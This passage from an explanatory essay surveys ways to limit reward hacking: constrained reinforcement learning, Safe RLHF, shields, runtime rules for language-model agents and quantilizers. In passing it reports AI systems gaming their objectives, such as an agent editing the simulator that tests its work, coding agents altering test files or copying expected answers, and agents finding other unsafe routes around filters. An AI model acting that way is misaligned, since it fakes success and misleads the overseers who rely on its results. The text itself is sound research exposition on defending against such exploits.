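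λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η (Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ)),

where η sets the size of the steps. The price rises while the system is over the limit and falls while it is under.

In the three-policy example, A and B tie at a price of 0.5, because 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8. Below that price the system prefers A, and above it B. Suppose η is 0.04, the price starts at 0, and the system finds the best policy in every round. It follows A for five rounds, which takes the price up to 0.60. After that, training repeats the same four rounds forever:

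| Price | A's score after the penalty | Policy followed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 7.60 | B | 0 |
| 0.56 | 7.76 | B | 0 |
| 0.52 | 7.92 | B | 0 |
| 0.48 | 8.08 | A | 4 |

The average cost over the four rounds is 1, as the designers asked. But no single round has a cost of 1, and a designer who stopped training in the wrong round would deploy A, whose cost is four times the limit. Real training changes the policy more gradually, but the problem remains. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) notes that the standard method guarantees that the averages of the policies and multipliers converge, but not that the final ones do.

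Fixing the multiplier at 0.5 would not help, because A, B and every mixture of them would score 8, so maximizing the score would not favor the right mixture. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) deals with cases like this by letting the policy observe the current multipliers.

### The zero duality gap

In many optimisation problems, penalties are a poor substitute for constraints, because no set of penalty weights leads to the best solution that satisfies the constraints. For any penalty weights, the maximum value of the Lagrangian is at least as high as the best reward achievable within the constraints. The duality gap is the difference that remains when we choose the weights that make this maximum as low as possible.

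In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that the duality gap is zero when rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare.

The proof averages the occupancy measures of two policies, the best one under a strict limit and the best one under a loose limit. Some policy has exactly this average as its occupancy measure, and its reward and cost are both halfway between those of the original two. The best reward under a limit halfway between the strict and loose ones is therefore at least the average of the two rewards. So each further equal loosening of a limit raises the best reward by no more than the one before, and a standard theorem then gives a gap of zero.

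In the example, the best proxy score for a limit d between 0 and 4 is 8 + 0.5d, which is 8.5 when d is 1. The Lagrangian's lowest peak is also 8.5, at a multiplier of 0.5. This multiplier is also the amount the best score would rise if the limit were raised by 1. If the system couldn't mix policies, its best score within the limit would be B's 8, leaving a gap of 0.5 below the Lagrangian's lowest peak.

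A neural network cannot represent every possible policy. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap then grows at most in proportion to the network's error, but they acknowledge that commonly used networks are often too restricted for this to apply. The result can also fail when designers are unsure how the environment behaves and want the limit to hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the gap is above zero and disappears only when the uncertainty does.

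The theorem justifies the method, but it also implies that constraints don't give designers any trade-offs that penalties can't reach. If the gap is zero, there are fixed penalty weights under which no policy scores higher than the constrained solution. Paternain and colleagues conclude that varying the limits produces the same set of trade-offs as varying the weights. The advantage of constraints must therefore come from being easier to state or from training that enforces them more reliably.

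### Staying within limits during training

Multiplier methods let a system break its limits while it learns, as the example did for its first five rounds. This may not matter in a simulation, but a factory robot could damage itself or hurt someone. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method designed to keep every policy within the limits during training.

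At each update, the method uses data from the current policy to estimate how a small change would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change that most increases the estimated reward while keeping the estimated cost within the limit and the new policy within a distance δ of the old one. It recalculates the multipliers from scratch at each update instead of adjusting the previous ones. If a bad step pushes the cost over the limit and no small change can bring it back under, the next update ignores the reward and only reduces the cost.

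Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far one such update can overshoot:

C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, when the new policy chooses one action instead of the old policy. Smaller steps give a smaller overshoot, but the bound is very loose. If γ is 0.99 and δ is 0.01, the possible overshoot is about 1,400 times ε. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so at these settings the bound is useful only if ε is below about 0.07. The bound also applies to an idealised update, which the practical algorithm only approximates.

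The method did better in experiments than the bound suggests. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe area, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. Their method kept costs close to the limit in every environment. An ordinary multiplier method usually ended within the limit but often exceeded it during training. In one case, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, and its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could. This resembles Arbital's pattern, in which problems return when a system gains a new ability, although here the multiplier eventually caught up.

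Fixed penalties did much worse. With a penalty weight of 1, the same robot collected reward but incurred very high costs. With a weight of 5, it avoided the costs but never learned to collect any reward.

In 2019 Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing constrained methods. They found that simple multiplier methods kept to the limits better than Constrained Policy Optimization did, which reversed the earlier result. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) cites Safety Gym among several works showing that multiplier methods can find good policies within the limits by the end of training.

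### Why limits are easier to state than weights

Roy and colleagues also ran the clearest test of the practical argument. They trained a video-game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 percent of the time, staying out of lava 99 percent of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99 percent of the time. They first tried penalties, with seven possible weights for each requirement, and trained a separate character for every combination of weights.

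| Requirements | Combinations tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did the task well |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did the task well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three requirements and did the task well |

The zero duality gap suggests that suitable weights existed and the search missed them, as long as the character could meet all three requirements with room to spare. A finer or cleverer search might have found them, but each new requirement multiplies the number of combinations of weights to try, which is a serious problem for anyone who adds penalties one at a time.

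Roy and colleagues replaced the weights with frequencies. Each cost is 1 when the character shows the behaviour and 0 when it doesn't, so its average is the share of time the character spends on it. The designer sets a limit, such as "at most 1 percent", and training finds the multiplier. Limits are this easy to set only for yes-or-no costs. For other costs, designers may not know what a reasonable limit is, and Roy and colleagues mention researchers who had to train an unconstrained system first to find out.

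Adding constraints caused a different problem. The character could do the task under any one of five constraints, but when Roy and colleagues imposed all five together, it satisfied them all but never learned to reach the goal. It had settled into a trivial behaviour that it could hardly change without breaking one of them. They solved this by adding a sixth constraint requiring the character to reach its goal in 99 percent of episodes. The character then learned the task first and satisfied the other constraints later.

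The result was even worse when the constraint was impossible to satisfy. Forbidding the character from ever touching the ground made the multiplier keep growing until learning collapsed. Rescaling the multipliers so that they add up to at most 1 prevented the collapse.

A designer who patches exploits by adding constraints could run into either problem. Each new constraint may be reasonable alone, yet the full set may leave the system unable to learn the task. Requiring the system to succeed at the task helps only if the designer can measure success. If the measure is the same proxy that the system exploits, the added constraint only requires a high proxy score.

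### Constraints in language-model training

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its predictions become the proxy reward. But people want answers to be both helpful and harmless, and when they give a single preference for each pair, they have to trade helpfulness off against harmlessness.

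In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked workers to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to mark each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. They then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the safety judgments, where a cost above zero meant that an answer was harmful. Workers agreed with one another on 69 percent of helpfulness judgments and 67 percent of safety judgments, compared with 62 percent when they had to give one overall preference.

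Over three rounds of training with Dai and colleagues' method, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent, and human evaluators found the answers more helpful. Dai and colleagues also compared one round of their method with training under seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights gave smaller improvements than their method's adjustable multiplier.

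The fall in harmful answers was only partly due to the constraint. From the second round onwards, researchers attacked the model, collected the prompts that exposed new weaknesses and added them to the training data. This repeated patching was meant to improve the cost model, and the constraint applied whatever the cost model had learned so far.

Dai and colleagues also had to weaken the constraint. They first limited the cost of every answer to every prompt, but this was hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. With an average limit of zero, nine answers with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 9. They added an adjustable safety margin to the average, which makes harmful answers less likely but doesn't rule them out.

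More recent methods try to strengthen this guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and trades off reward against cost as the model writes its answer.

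Moskovitz and colleagues use constraints to limit the proxy reward itself. Pushing a proxy higher often improves the true objective up to a point, which they call the proxy point, and harms it after that. In their experiment, a small language model continued everyday conversations and received two rewards, one for using wording similar to a reference reply and one for matching its intent. An average of other text-quality measures stood in for human judgment.

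They first found the proxy point of each reward, then trained the model to stay as close as possible to its original behaviour while bringing each reward exactly to that point. This gave better results than a fixed combination of the two rewards, and the results held up better when training ran three times as long. Setting the targets 10 percent too high or too low made the results worse.

This approach has an advantage over a list of prohibitions because nobody has to name an exploit in advance. But it requires some access to the true objective, which designers must measure to find the turning point. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest periodically pausing training to collect human evaluations. They tested the method on only one task with two rewards, so it is unclear how well it would work for a coding agent with many possible exploits.

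### Capping an estimate of exploitation

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to constrain exploitation more directly. They compare a model's answers after RLHF with those of its earlier version, and from the differences they reconstruct a reward that would explain what training changed. They then use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into separate features, to divide this reward into parts that people can inspect. One feature might respond to padding and another to stock refusal phrases.

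Next they take a small set of answers known to be exploits and look for features that contribute an unusually large amount to the reward on those answers. These features' total contribution is the estimated "hacking" component, and the rest of the reward is the clean component. One of their four remedies trains the model to maximise the clean component while keeping the average hacking component below a cap, typically 10 to 20 percent of its original level. A multiplier rises when the model exceeds the cap and falls when it doesn't.

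| Training method | True reward | Gap between proxy and true reward | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original proxy reward | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Cap on the hacking component | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% |
| Fixed penalty on the hacking component | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |

The first two measures come from a test where a known reward model stood in for the true objective. The cap worked well, but a fixed penalty on the same features did slightly better on all three measures. The benefit therefore seems to come more from finding the right features than from treating them as a constraint. The cap's main advantage is that nobody has to tune the size of the penalty.

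Beigi and colleagues need about 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of exploitation, and they acknowledge that this limits the method against exploits nobody has anticipated. Any guarantee from the cap also applies only to the estimated hacking component. An exploit that works through features outside that component counts as clean reward, so training would reinforce it.

### A limit that holds while results get worse

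The three-policy example has so far left out the true scores. Adding them shows the central limitation of constrained reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Proxy score | True score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 8 | −5 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Policy A is an exploit that the designers know about and the cost measures. Policy B is a worse exploit that nobody has noticed, so it has no cost. Policy C is honest work. Without a limit on cost, the system follows A and its true score is 0. With a limit of 1, it follows A a quarter of the time and B the rest, and its true score is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × (−5) = −3.75.

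The method has worked correctly. The cost is exactly at its limit, the duality gap is zero, and the multiplier has the correct value of 0.5. A stricter limit would make the outcome worse, because lowering the limit by one unit moves another quarter of the system's time from A to B and reduces the true score by 1.25. At a limit of zero, the system would always follow B and its true score would be −5.

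A constrained method that works as intended guarantees that the named cost stays within its limit, usually on average and only as well as the designers can measure it. It doesn't guarantee that any single episode stays within the limit, which is what shields aim to do, and it guarantees nothing about harms that the cost leaves out. Osei's cleaning grid had no such harms because the cost covered every exploit.

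Supporters can reply that the designers should add a cost for B as well. Suppose following B incurs a second cost of 1, and the limit on that cost is zero. The system then follows A a quarter of the time and C the rest, and the true score rises to 4.5. Any weight above 2 on the second cost would rank B below C. As with policy E in the five-policy table, the designers can leave B available as long as honest work ranks above it.

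This is also the best reply to the endless chain of loopholes in the happiness example. The example shows that another loophole always exists, but not that each is as easy and rewarding to use as the last. If every new constraint makes the remaining exploits harder to carry out, honest work may eventually become the better option. For example, a spending cap or a deadline may barely hinder an honest project while ruling out schemes that need a large budget or years of preparation.

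The reply works best when constraints hinder exploits much more than honest work. Tight limits can also make a system less useful, since one that considers only the next minute can't manage a long project. The designers also still have to find out about B. They would see little sign of it in the training record, because the cost is where they want it and the proxy score has only slipped from 10 to 8.5, as they would expect after adding a limit. To see that the true score has dropped to −3.75, they would have to measure the true objective separately.

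## The case for shields that permit only proven-safe actions

Constrained methods can exceed their limits in some episodes and early in training, which is unacceptable when a single failure does lasting damage. A shield checks every action from the first step of training onwards and blocks any that could lead to a violation of a stated safety rule.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines. The main attraction is that the proof doesn't depend on how the system learns. Engineers need to verify only the component that filters the system's actions, which is much simpler than a large neural network.

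### How to build a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre hot water tank. A controller opens and closes the inlet valve, and reinforcement learning searches for the settings that use the least energy. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open.

The designers first write the safety rule in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. It uses G for "always" and X for "at the next step". The tank's rule has four parts:

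- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
- G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

The last two parts limit wear on the valve. Whenever it changes position, it must keep the new position for three seconds in total.

Next, the designers write an abstract model of the environment that covers only what matters to the rule. For the tank, the model describes how the water level can change when the valve is open or closed. It leaves out energy use, which the designers don't understand in advance and the learning algorithm has to discover.

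A computer then combines the rule and the model into a game between the controller and the environment. The environment can do anything the model allows, and the controller loses if the rule is ever broken. To solve the game, the computer marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks every state from which the environment can force the controller into a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the winning region, where the controller can always follow the rule. The tank's game has 602 states, and most of them are winning.

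Finally, the shield allows an action only if it leads to the winning region whatever the environment does next. In the tank, this stops the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could let in 6 litres and raise the level from 94 litres to the forbidden 100. A filter that looked only one second ahead would allow the valve to open at 97 litres, and a second later the controller might have to choose between overflowing the tank and closing the valve too early.

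### Filtering options and correcting choices

A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the system a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the system choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) points out that both use the same solution to the game, so they allow the same actions.

When a post-shield replaces an unsafe action, the designers have to decide what reward to give the action that the system originally chose. They can punish it or give it the reward that the replacement earned. If they give it the replacement's reward, the system has no reason to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always corrects them. Punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions either, so in both cases the designers must leave the shield on after training.

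### What the proof guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the system never breaks the rule and that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, taking the action would create a chance of breaking the rule later. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The model includes everything the environment can do. If 3 litres a second flowed into the tank, the guarantee would lapse.
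- The shield observes the relevant facts correctly. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that a shield can keep a system out of states marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system recognises an object.
- The system starts in the winning region. If no safe action exists, neither does the shield, and the designers have to weaken the rule.

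The system can still learn the best policy that the shield allows if its learning algorithm would work without the shield and the shield stays the same during training. The second condition matters for the patching loop because each change to the shield gives the system a new problem to learn.

In the experiments, shields often helped learning. A simulated car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded one learned faster and never crashed. In the submarine game Seaquest, a shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the system's performance.

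### Accepting a small risk

Sometimes no action is completely safe. A delivery drone can't rule out a sudden gust of wind, so a shield that required certainty might ground it. Probabilistic shields allow a small risk instead. Koenighofer and colleagues tested them on a simulated drone that had a 5 percent chance of being pushed off course by the wind. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on a long detour around a building. Shields that allowed a 3 or 5 percent risk over the next 20 steps let it take a shorter route between buildings. With these shields, the drone also learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield.

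These shields don't guarantee that the total risk stays below the limit. At each step, the usual design checks whether the system could still keep the risk low if it behaved as safely as possible from then on. A system can pass this check every time and still take another risk at each step.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no design fully solves this problem. In the paper's example, chance sends a system to one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room offers a safe action and a disastrous one, and the designers accept a 50 percent risk of disaster. A policy can therefore take the disastrous action in one room and stay within the limit, but not in both. The shield observes only the room that the system has reached. If it allows the disastrous action in both rooms, it permits an unacceptable policy, but if it blocks the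 action in either room, it interferes with an acceptable one.

Heck and colleagues keep the safety guarantee but give up some of the agent's freedom. Their shield starts by allowing only the safest actions, then adds permissions one at a time as long as the total risk stays within the limit. The result depends on the order in which permissions are added, because a useless one granted early can leave too little of the risk limit for a useful one later.

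Designers may also not know the probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate them from samples and build a shield for the worst case that fits the data. The shield is then safe with high confidence, and the system can earn more reward as designers collect more samples.

### Why shields cannot be added one at a time

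Building a shield against each new exploit and using it alongside the old ones can fail, as an invented example shows. A boat drifts one column to the right at each step and can stay in its row or move one row up or down. It starts in A2 and is safe once it has passed column C.

| | Column A | Column B | Column C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | | | Rock |
| Row 2 | Start | | Swimmers |
| Row 3 | | | Clear |

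One shield keeps the boat off the rock, and another keeps it away from the swimmers. Each works when used alone. The table compares running both together with solving the game again for the combined rule.

| Boat's position | Rock shield allows | Swimmer shield allows | Both allow | Shield for the combined rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | B1, B2, B3 | B1, B2, B3 | B1, B2, B3 | B2, B3 |
| B1 | C2 | C1 | Nothing | Never reached |
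| B2 | C2, C3 | C1, C3 | C3 | C3 |
| B3 | C2, C3 | C3 | C3 | C3 |

B1 is a trap when the two shields are used together. The rock shield lets the boat enter B1 because it could leave through C2, and the swimmer shield lets it enter because it could leave through C1. But the rock shield blocks C1 and the swimmer shield blocks C2, so the boat can't get out. The shield for the combined rule prevents this by blocking entry to B1.

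Checking rules in pairs isn't enough either. Suppose a third rule puts C3 off limits. The boat can still follow any two of the three rules, but not all three.

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) write in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that two shields can be combined directly only if they share at least one allowed action in every state. Alshiekh and colleagues avoid this problem by combining all the rules into one before solving the game.

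The same conflict occurs in robotics, where engineers often use control barrier functions, formulas that limit a robot's movements so that it stays in a safe region. *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Yang and He, 2026) describes a case much like B1, in which a standard controller's command led to a state where a drone could satisfy either of two limits but not both. Yang and He's controller monitors how much room the limits leave and acts before that room runs out.

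In *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, Sah and Keshavan (2026) measured how often such conflicts arise when several robots share responsibility for avoiding one another. In about half of all control steps in their simulations, no available command satisfied every limit, and 118 of 160 runs broke a safety rule. Dividing the responsibility better reduced these figures to 6.2 percent of steps and 24 runs.

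Solving one large game is the surest remedy, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables in the model. Brorholt and colleagues show how to split the game up in some cases. In one example, each car in a line must keep its distance from the one in front. Most of the cars can't have a shield of their own, because a car can't stop the one behind from hitting it, and after a crash it can't control its distance from the car ahead. If each car's shield may assume that the car behind also has a working shield, the separate shields exist, and a computer can build them in seconds instead of hours. Designers who add rules one at a time would need similar assumptions about how the rules interact.

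### Runtime rules for language-model agents

Developers now put similar filters around language-model agents, systems that send emails, edit files or make payments by calling software tools. These filters usually check each proposed call against a list of rules and rarely solve a game first.

Shawn Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a filter of this kind can enforce. It can limit how much an assistant transfers to any recipient in a day by keeping a running total for each one. It can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it must allow or block the payment before any confirmation could follow. To enforce a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, the filter relies on a judge, usually another model, to identify personal information, and the judge can make mistakes. Designers can calibrate the judge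 to limit how many violations it misses, but sometimes the only setting that meets the limit blocks everything.

*AgentSpec* (2025) tested hand-written rules on a simulated household robot. Without the rules, the robot carried out 78.57 percent of the instructions that would break or drop things and 68.75 percent of those that would damage property. With the rules, it carried out no hazardous instructions in any of ten categories, while its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.62 to 54.26 percent. However, the researchers had written the rules from detailed descriptions of the same risks. When OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, wrote the rules from a few examples, they caught 95.56 percent of new household hazards and 87.26 percent of risky code.

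*AgentSpec* checks actions one step at a time, so it could let an agent into a trap like B1. Among newer systems, *VIGIL* (2026) checks rules about the order of events over an agent's whole run, and *ProbGuard* (2025) uses a learned model to predict violations.

Blocking unsafe actions doesn't necessarily lead to safe work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of agent safety. In one, a filter blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that nobody has replicated this result. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found a case where filters raised task success, because the blocked actions would have silently corrupted data and made the task impossible to complete. Filters probably help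 most when an agent can find an acceptable alternative to the blocked action.

Ray explains that results like these are hard to predict because blocking an action changes what the agent tries next. Developers therefore can't always use recordings of agents that ran without a filter to work out how well one will perform.

### Permitting only what is known to be good

A shield still starts from a description of what must not happen. A stricter approach is to list what may happen and block everything else. For example, one *AgentSpec* rule stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of objects that can safely get wet, such as houseplants. The rule blocks pouring liquid onto a laptop without anyone having to anticipate that case.

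Arbital proposes something similar for concepts too complicated to list. The system would learn a conservative category from approved examples, drawing a simple boundary that admits as little else as possible. A system asked to make a burrito would make one much like those it had seen, without needing a list of poisons to avoid. In the happiness example, an approved list would have excluded heroin, cocaine and the newly invented drug from the start.

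An approved list also excludes good ideas that nobody has approved yet. A harmless-looking permission can cover a great deal. If an agent may run any Python script, its approved list has one entry and excludes almost nothing. A series of approved actions can also do harm that none of them would do alone, so designers may still need to check where actions could lead, as a shield does.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a more ambitious programme with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof can set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. The tank's shield has small versions of all three parts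 in its model of the water level, its temporal-logic rule and its solved game.

Critics doubt that this approach can extend to the dangers people worry about most. Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs are about symbols and not the physical world, and that threats such as engineered diseases involve systems too complex to model accurately enough. Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to be exact if it accounts for its uncertainty, and that proofs about narrower tasks would still be valuable.

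Writing the specification is a separate difficulty. Dantas and colleagues report that when language models translated plain instructions into a formal planning language, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the translations on one benchmark had the right meaning. A proof based on a mistranslated rule can be valid and still give false assurance. More capable models may translate better, but someone still has to decide what the rule should be.

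### The gap between the model and the world

If designers replace a flawed reward with a proof about a flawed model, the system can exploit the model's errors instead. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies this problem by keeping the reward fixed and comparing two models of how the environment responds to actions. The paper calls the models exploitable if some policy scores higher than another under one model but lower under the other. If one of the models is the real world, a system that plans with the other may choose the policy that performs worse in reality.

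As with hackable rewards, exploitation is unavoidable when the available policies include an open set, unless one of the two models is trivial or they are equivalent.

When the list of policies is finite, there is nearly always a different reward that doesn't reverse the ranking of any two policies. The proof gradually changes the original reward into its negative, which reverses every ranking. Stopping when two policies first tie gives a reward that differs from the original but hasn't yet reversed any ranking. This argument doesn't work for models of the environment. Probabilities can't be negative and must add up to one, so a model can't be changed into its negative. A policy's value also doesn't change linearly with the probabilities.

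The paper gives an example with three policies: one earns a point at every step, one never earns any, and one earns points in only one of two states. Every possible model ranks them in the same order, so no error in the model could mislead anyone about which policy is best. The paper shows that finite lists carry no general guarantee against exploitation, but not that they always lead to it. When they avoid exploitation is still an open question.

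The paper also works out how far ahead a system can plan if its designers tolerate small reversals. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states, and let ε be the largest reversal the designers will accept. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, planning is safe up to a horizon of

H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

The horizon H is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If δ is 0.01 and ε is 1, H is 11 steps. To plan 101 steps ahead with the same tolerance, the designers would have to cut δ to 0.0001. Planning about ten times further takes a model about a hundred times more accurate.

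This result is a bigger problem for systems that plan inside a model than for shields. A shield's model only has to include everything that can really happen, not rank policies correctly, and a very imprecise model can do that. However, a less precise model makes the shield block more actions. If the tank's designers allowed for inflows of up to 10 litres a second, the shield would have to stop the valve from opening when the tank held more than 69 litres, instead of 93.

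Leaving something out is more dangerous, because training searches for whatever earns reward. If an omitted possibility earns reward, a capable system may well find it, and the shield will have no basis for blocking it. In the electricity-grid example from Marklund and colleagues, the agent edits the simulator that tests its work. A shield that relied on the same simulator would approve the agent's unsafe changes.

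### Breaking a rule and exploiting a reward

A shield could have prevented the boat in CoastRunners from crashing into other boats. The boat would still have exploited its reward by circling the lagoon to collect points, because circling breaks no rule about collisions.

A rule that the boat must eventually finish the race wouldn't help much, because at no point would the boat have definitely broken it. Koenighofer and colleagues note that a shield can sometimes support such a rule by blocking actions that make success impossible, such as letting a drone's battery run out. Designers can also set a deadline, such as requiring the boat to pass the next checkpoint within 30 seconds. A shield can enforce the deadline if the boat is able to meet it, but the designers first have to recognise that they want the boat to progress around the course.

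Shields work best against exploitation when a rule can describe every exploit. In Osei's cleaning grid, a shield could stop the robot from covering dirt, and from picking it up when too few steps remain to reach the bin. This would prevent both ways of fooling the sensor.

For a coding agent, a rule against changing the test files could block every method of doing so, including methods nobody has thought of, as long as the shield can detect all changes to those files. This is an advantage over banning each trick as it appears. But the agent could still pass the tests without breaking the rule by copying the expected answers into its program.

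In the original five-policy table, one well-chosen rule might exclude A, B and C, leaving the honest policy D with the highest score. If the rule excluded only A, the shield would work as proved, but training would produce B.

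## The case for limiting optimisation instead of listing exploits

Even with caps on named costs and shields with stated rules, training can still produce policy B if nobody has described it. Supporters of limited optimisation conclude that a guarantee against unnamed exploits has to rest on something the designers do know. This is usually trusted behaviour, such as recordings of people doing the task or an existing policy that works tolerably well. The designers then limit how far training can move the system away from that behaviour.

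### Choosing at random from the best trusted actions

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, presented in 2016, is the simplest design of this kind. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, for example the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks them by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q and picks from those at random. If q is 1, the system imitates the person. As q shrinks, it comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action the person might take.

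Discarding the lower-scoring actions makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. Expected harm can therefore grow by at most the same factor:

Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) h(a)

Here h(a) is the non-negative harm from action a, D(a) is the action's trusted probability and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer. Suppose 1 trusted action in 10,000 is harmful and q is 1 percent. The quantilizer then does harm at most 1 time in 100. With 10,000 equally likely actions, it picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring, so the harmful action has a 1 in 100 chance if it is among them and no chance otherwise. A system that always took the highest-scoring action might choose the harmful one every time. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports Taylor's proof that quantilizing is the best strategy among those with this limit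 on harm.

The limit applies to harm before any hidden benefits are subtracted. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides true performance into the proxy reward and a hidden remainder, and shows that the guarantee is useful only if the remainder has an upper bound. Without one, large hidden benefits from some trusted actions can offset large hidden harms from others. The trusted behaviour then looks fine on average, even if all its highest-scoring actions are harmful.

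Carey also tested quantilizers on three tasks using recordings of human play. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the reward in all three. In a pinball game, for example, it trapped the ball bouncing indefinitely between two bumpers. The quantilizers had better true scores than ordinary reinforcement learning on every task, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping robot task and did somewhat worse on the other two. Most of the protection seems to have come from copying people, with little benefit from the added optimisation.

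The guarantee also weakens over a series of choices. If a system applies a 1 percent quantilizer separately at two steps, a harmful pair of actions can become 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely as under the trusted behaviour. An Alignment Forum post, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, extends quantilization to decisions with many steps and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the policy.

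*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that lowering q seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. A quantilizer also has no special reason to build the same limit into systems it creates. MIRI's summary suggests that a quantilizer could avoid handing its decisions to an unlimited optimiser if doing so is very unlikely under the trusted distribution, which requires that the trusted people rarely build such optimisers themselves.

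### What a correlated proxy guarantees

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) limits the whole policy instead of single actions. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, r, across the states and actions that a trusted reference policy visits, but can differ by any amount elsewhere. It defines reward hacking as occurring when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

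One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which the proxy is average speed and the true objective is short commutes. The two are correlated when people drive normally. But automated cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the slip roads, which kept motorway traffic flowing freely while the cars behind them waited. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation's breakdown could not be seen in their driving.

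A short derivation shows how distance from the reference policy limits the damage. Standardise both rewards, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Call them P for the proxy and T for the true reward. Let ρ₀ be the reference policy's occupancy measure and ρ the new policy's, and measure the distance between them by the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ (ρ − ρ₀)² / ρ₀

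Now split the true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder, T = rP + E. Under the reference policy, E has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r². If the new policy raises the average proxy reward by g, it raises the average true reward by

G = rg + Σ (ρ − ρ₀) E.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the size of a sum of products. Applied to √ρ₀ E and (ρ − ρ₀)/√ρ₀, it shows that the last term can't fall below −√((1 − r²)χ²). Therefore

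G ≥ rg − √((1 − r²)χ²).

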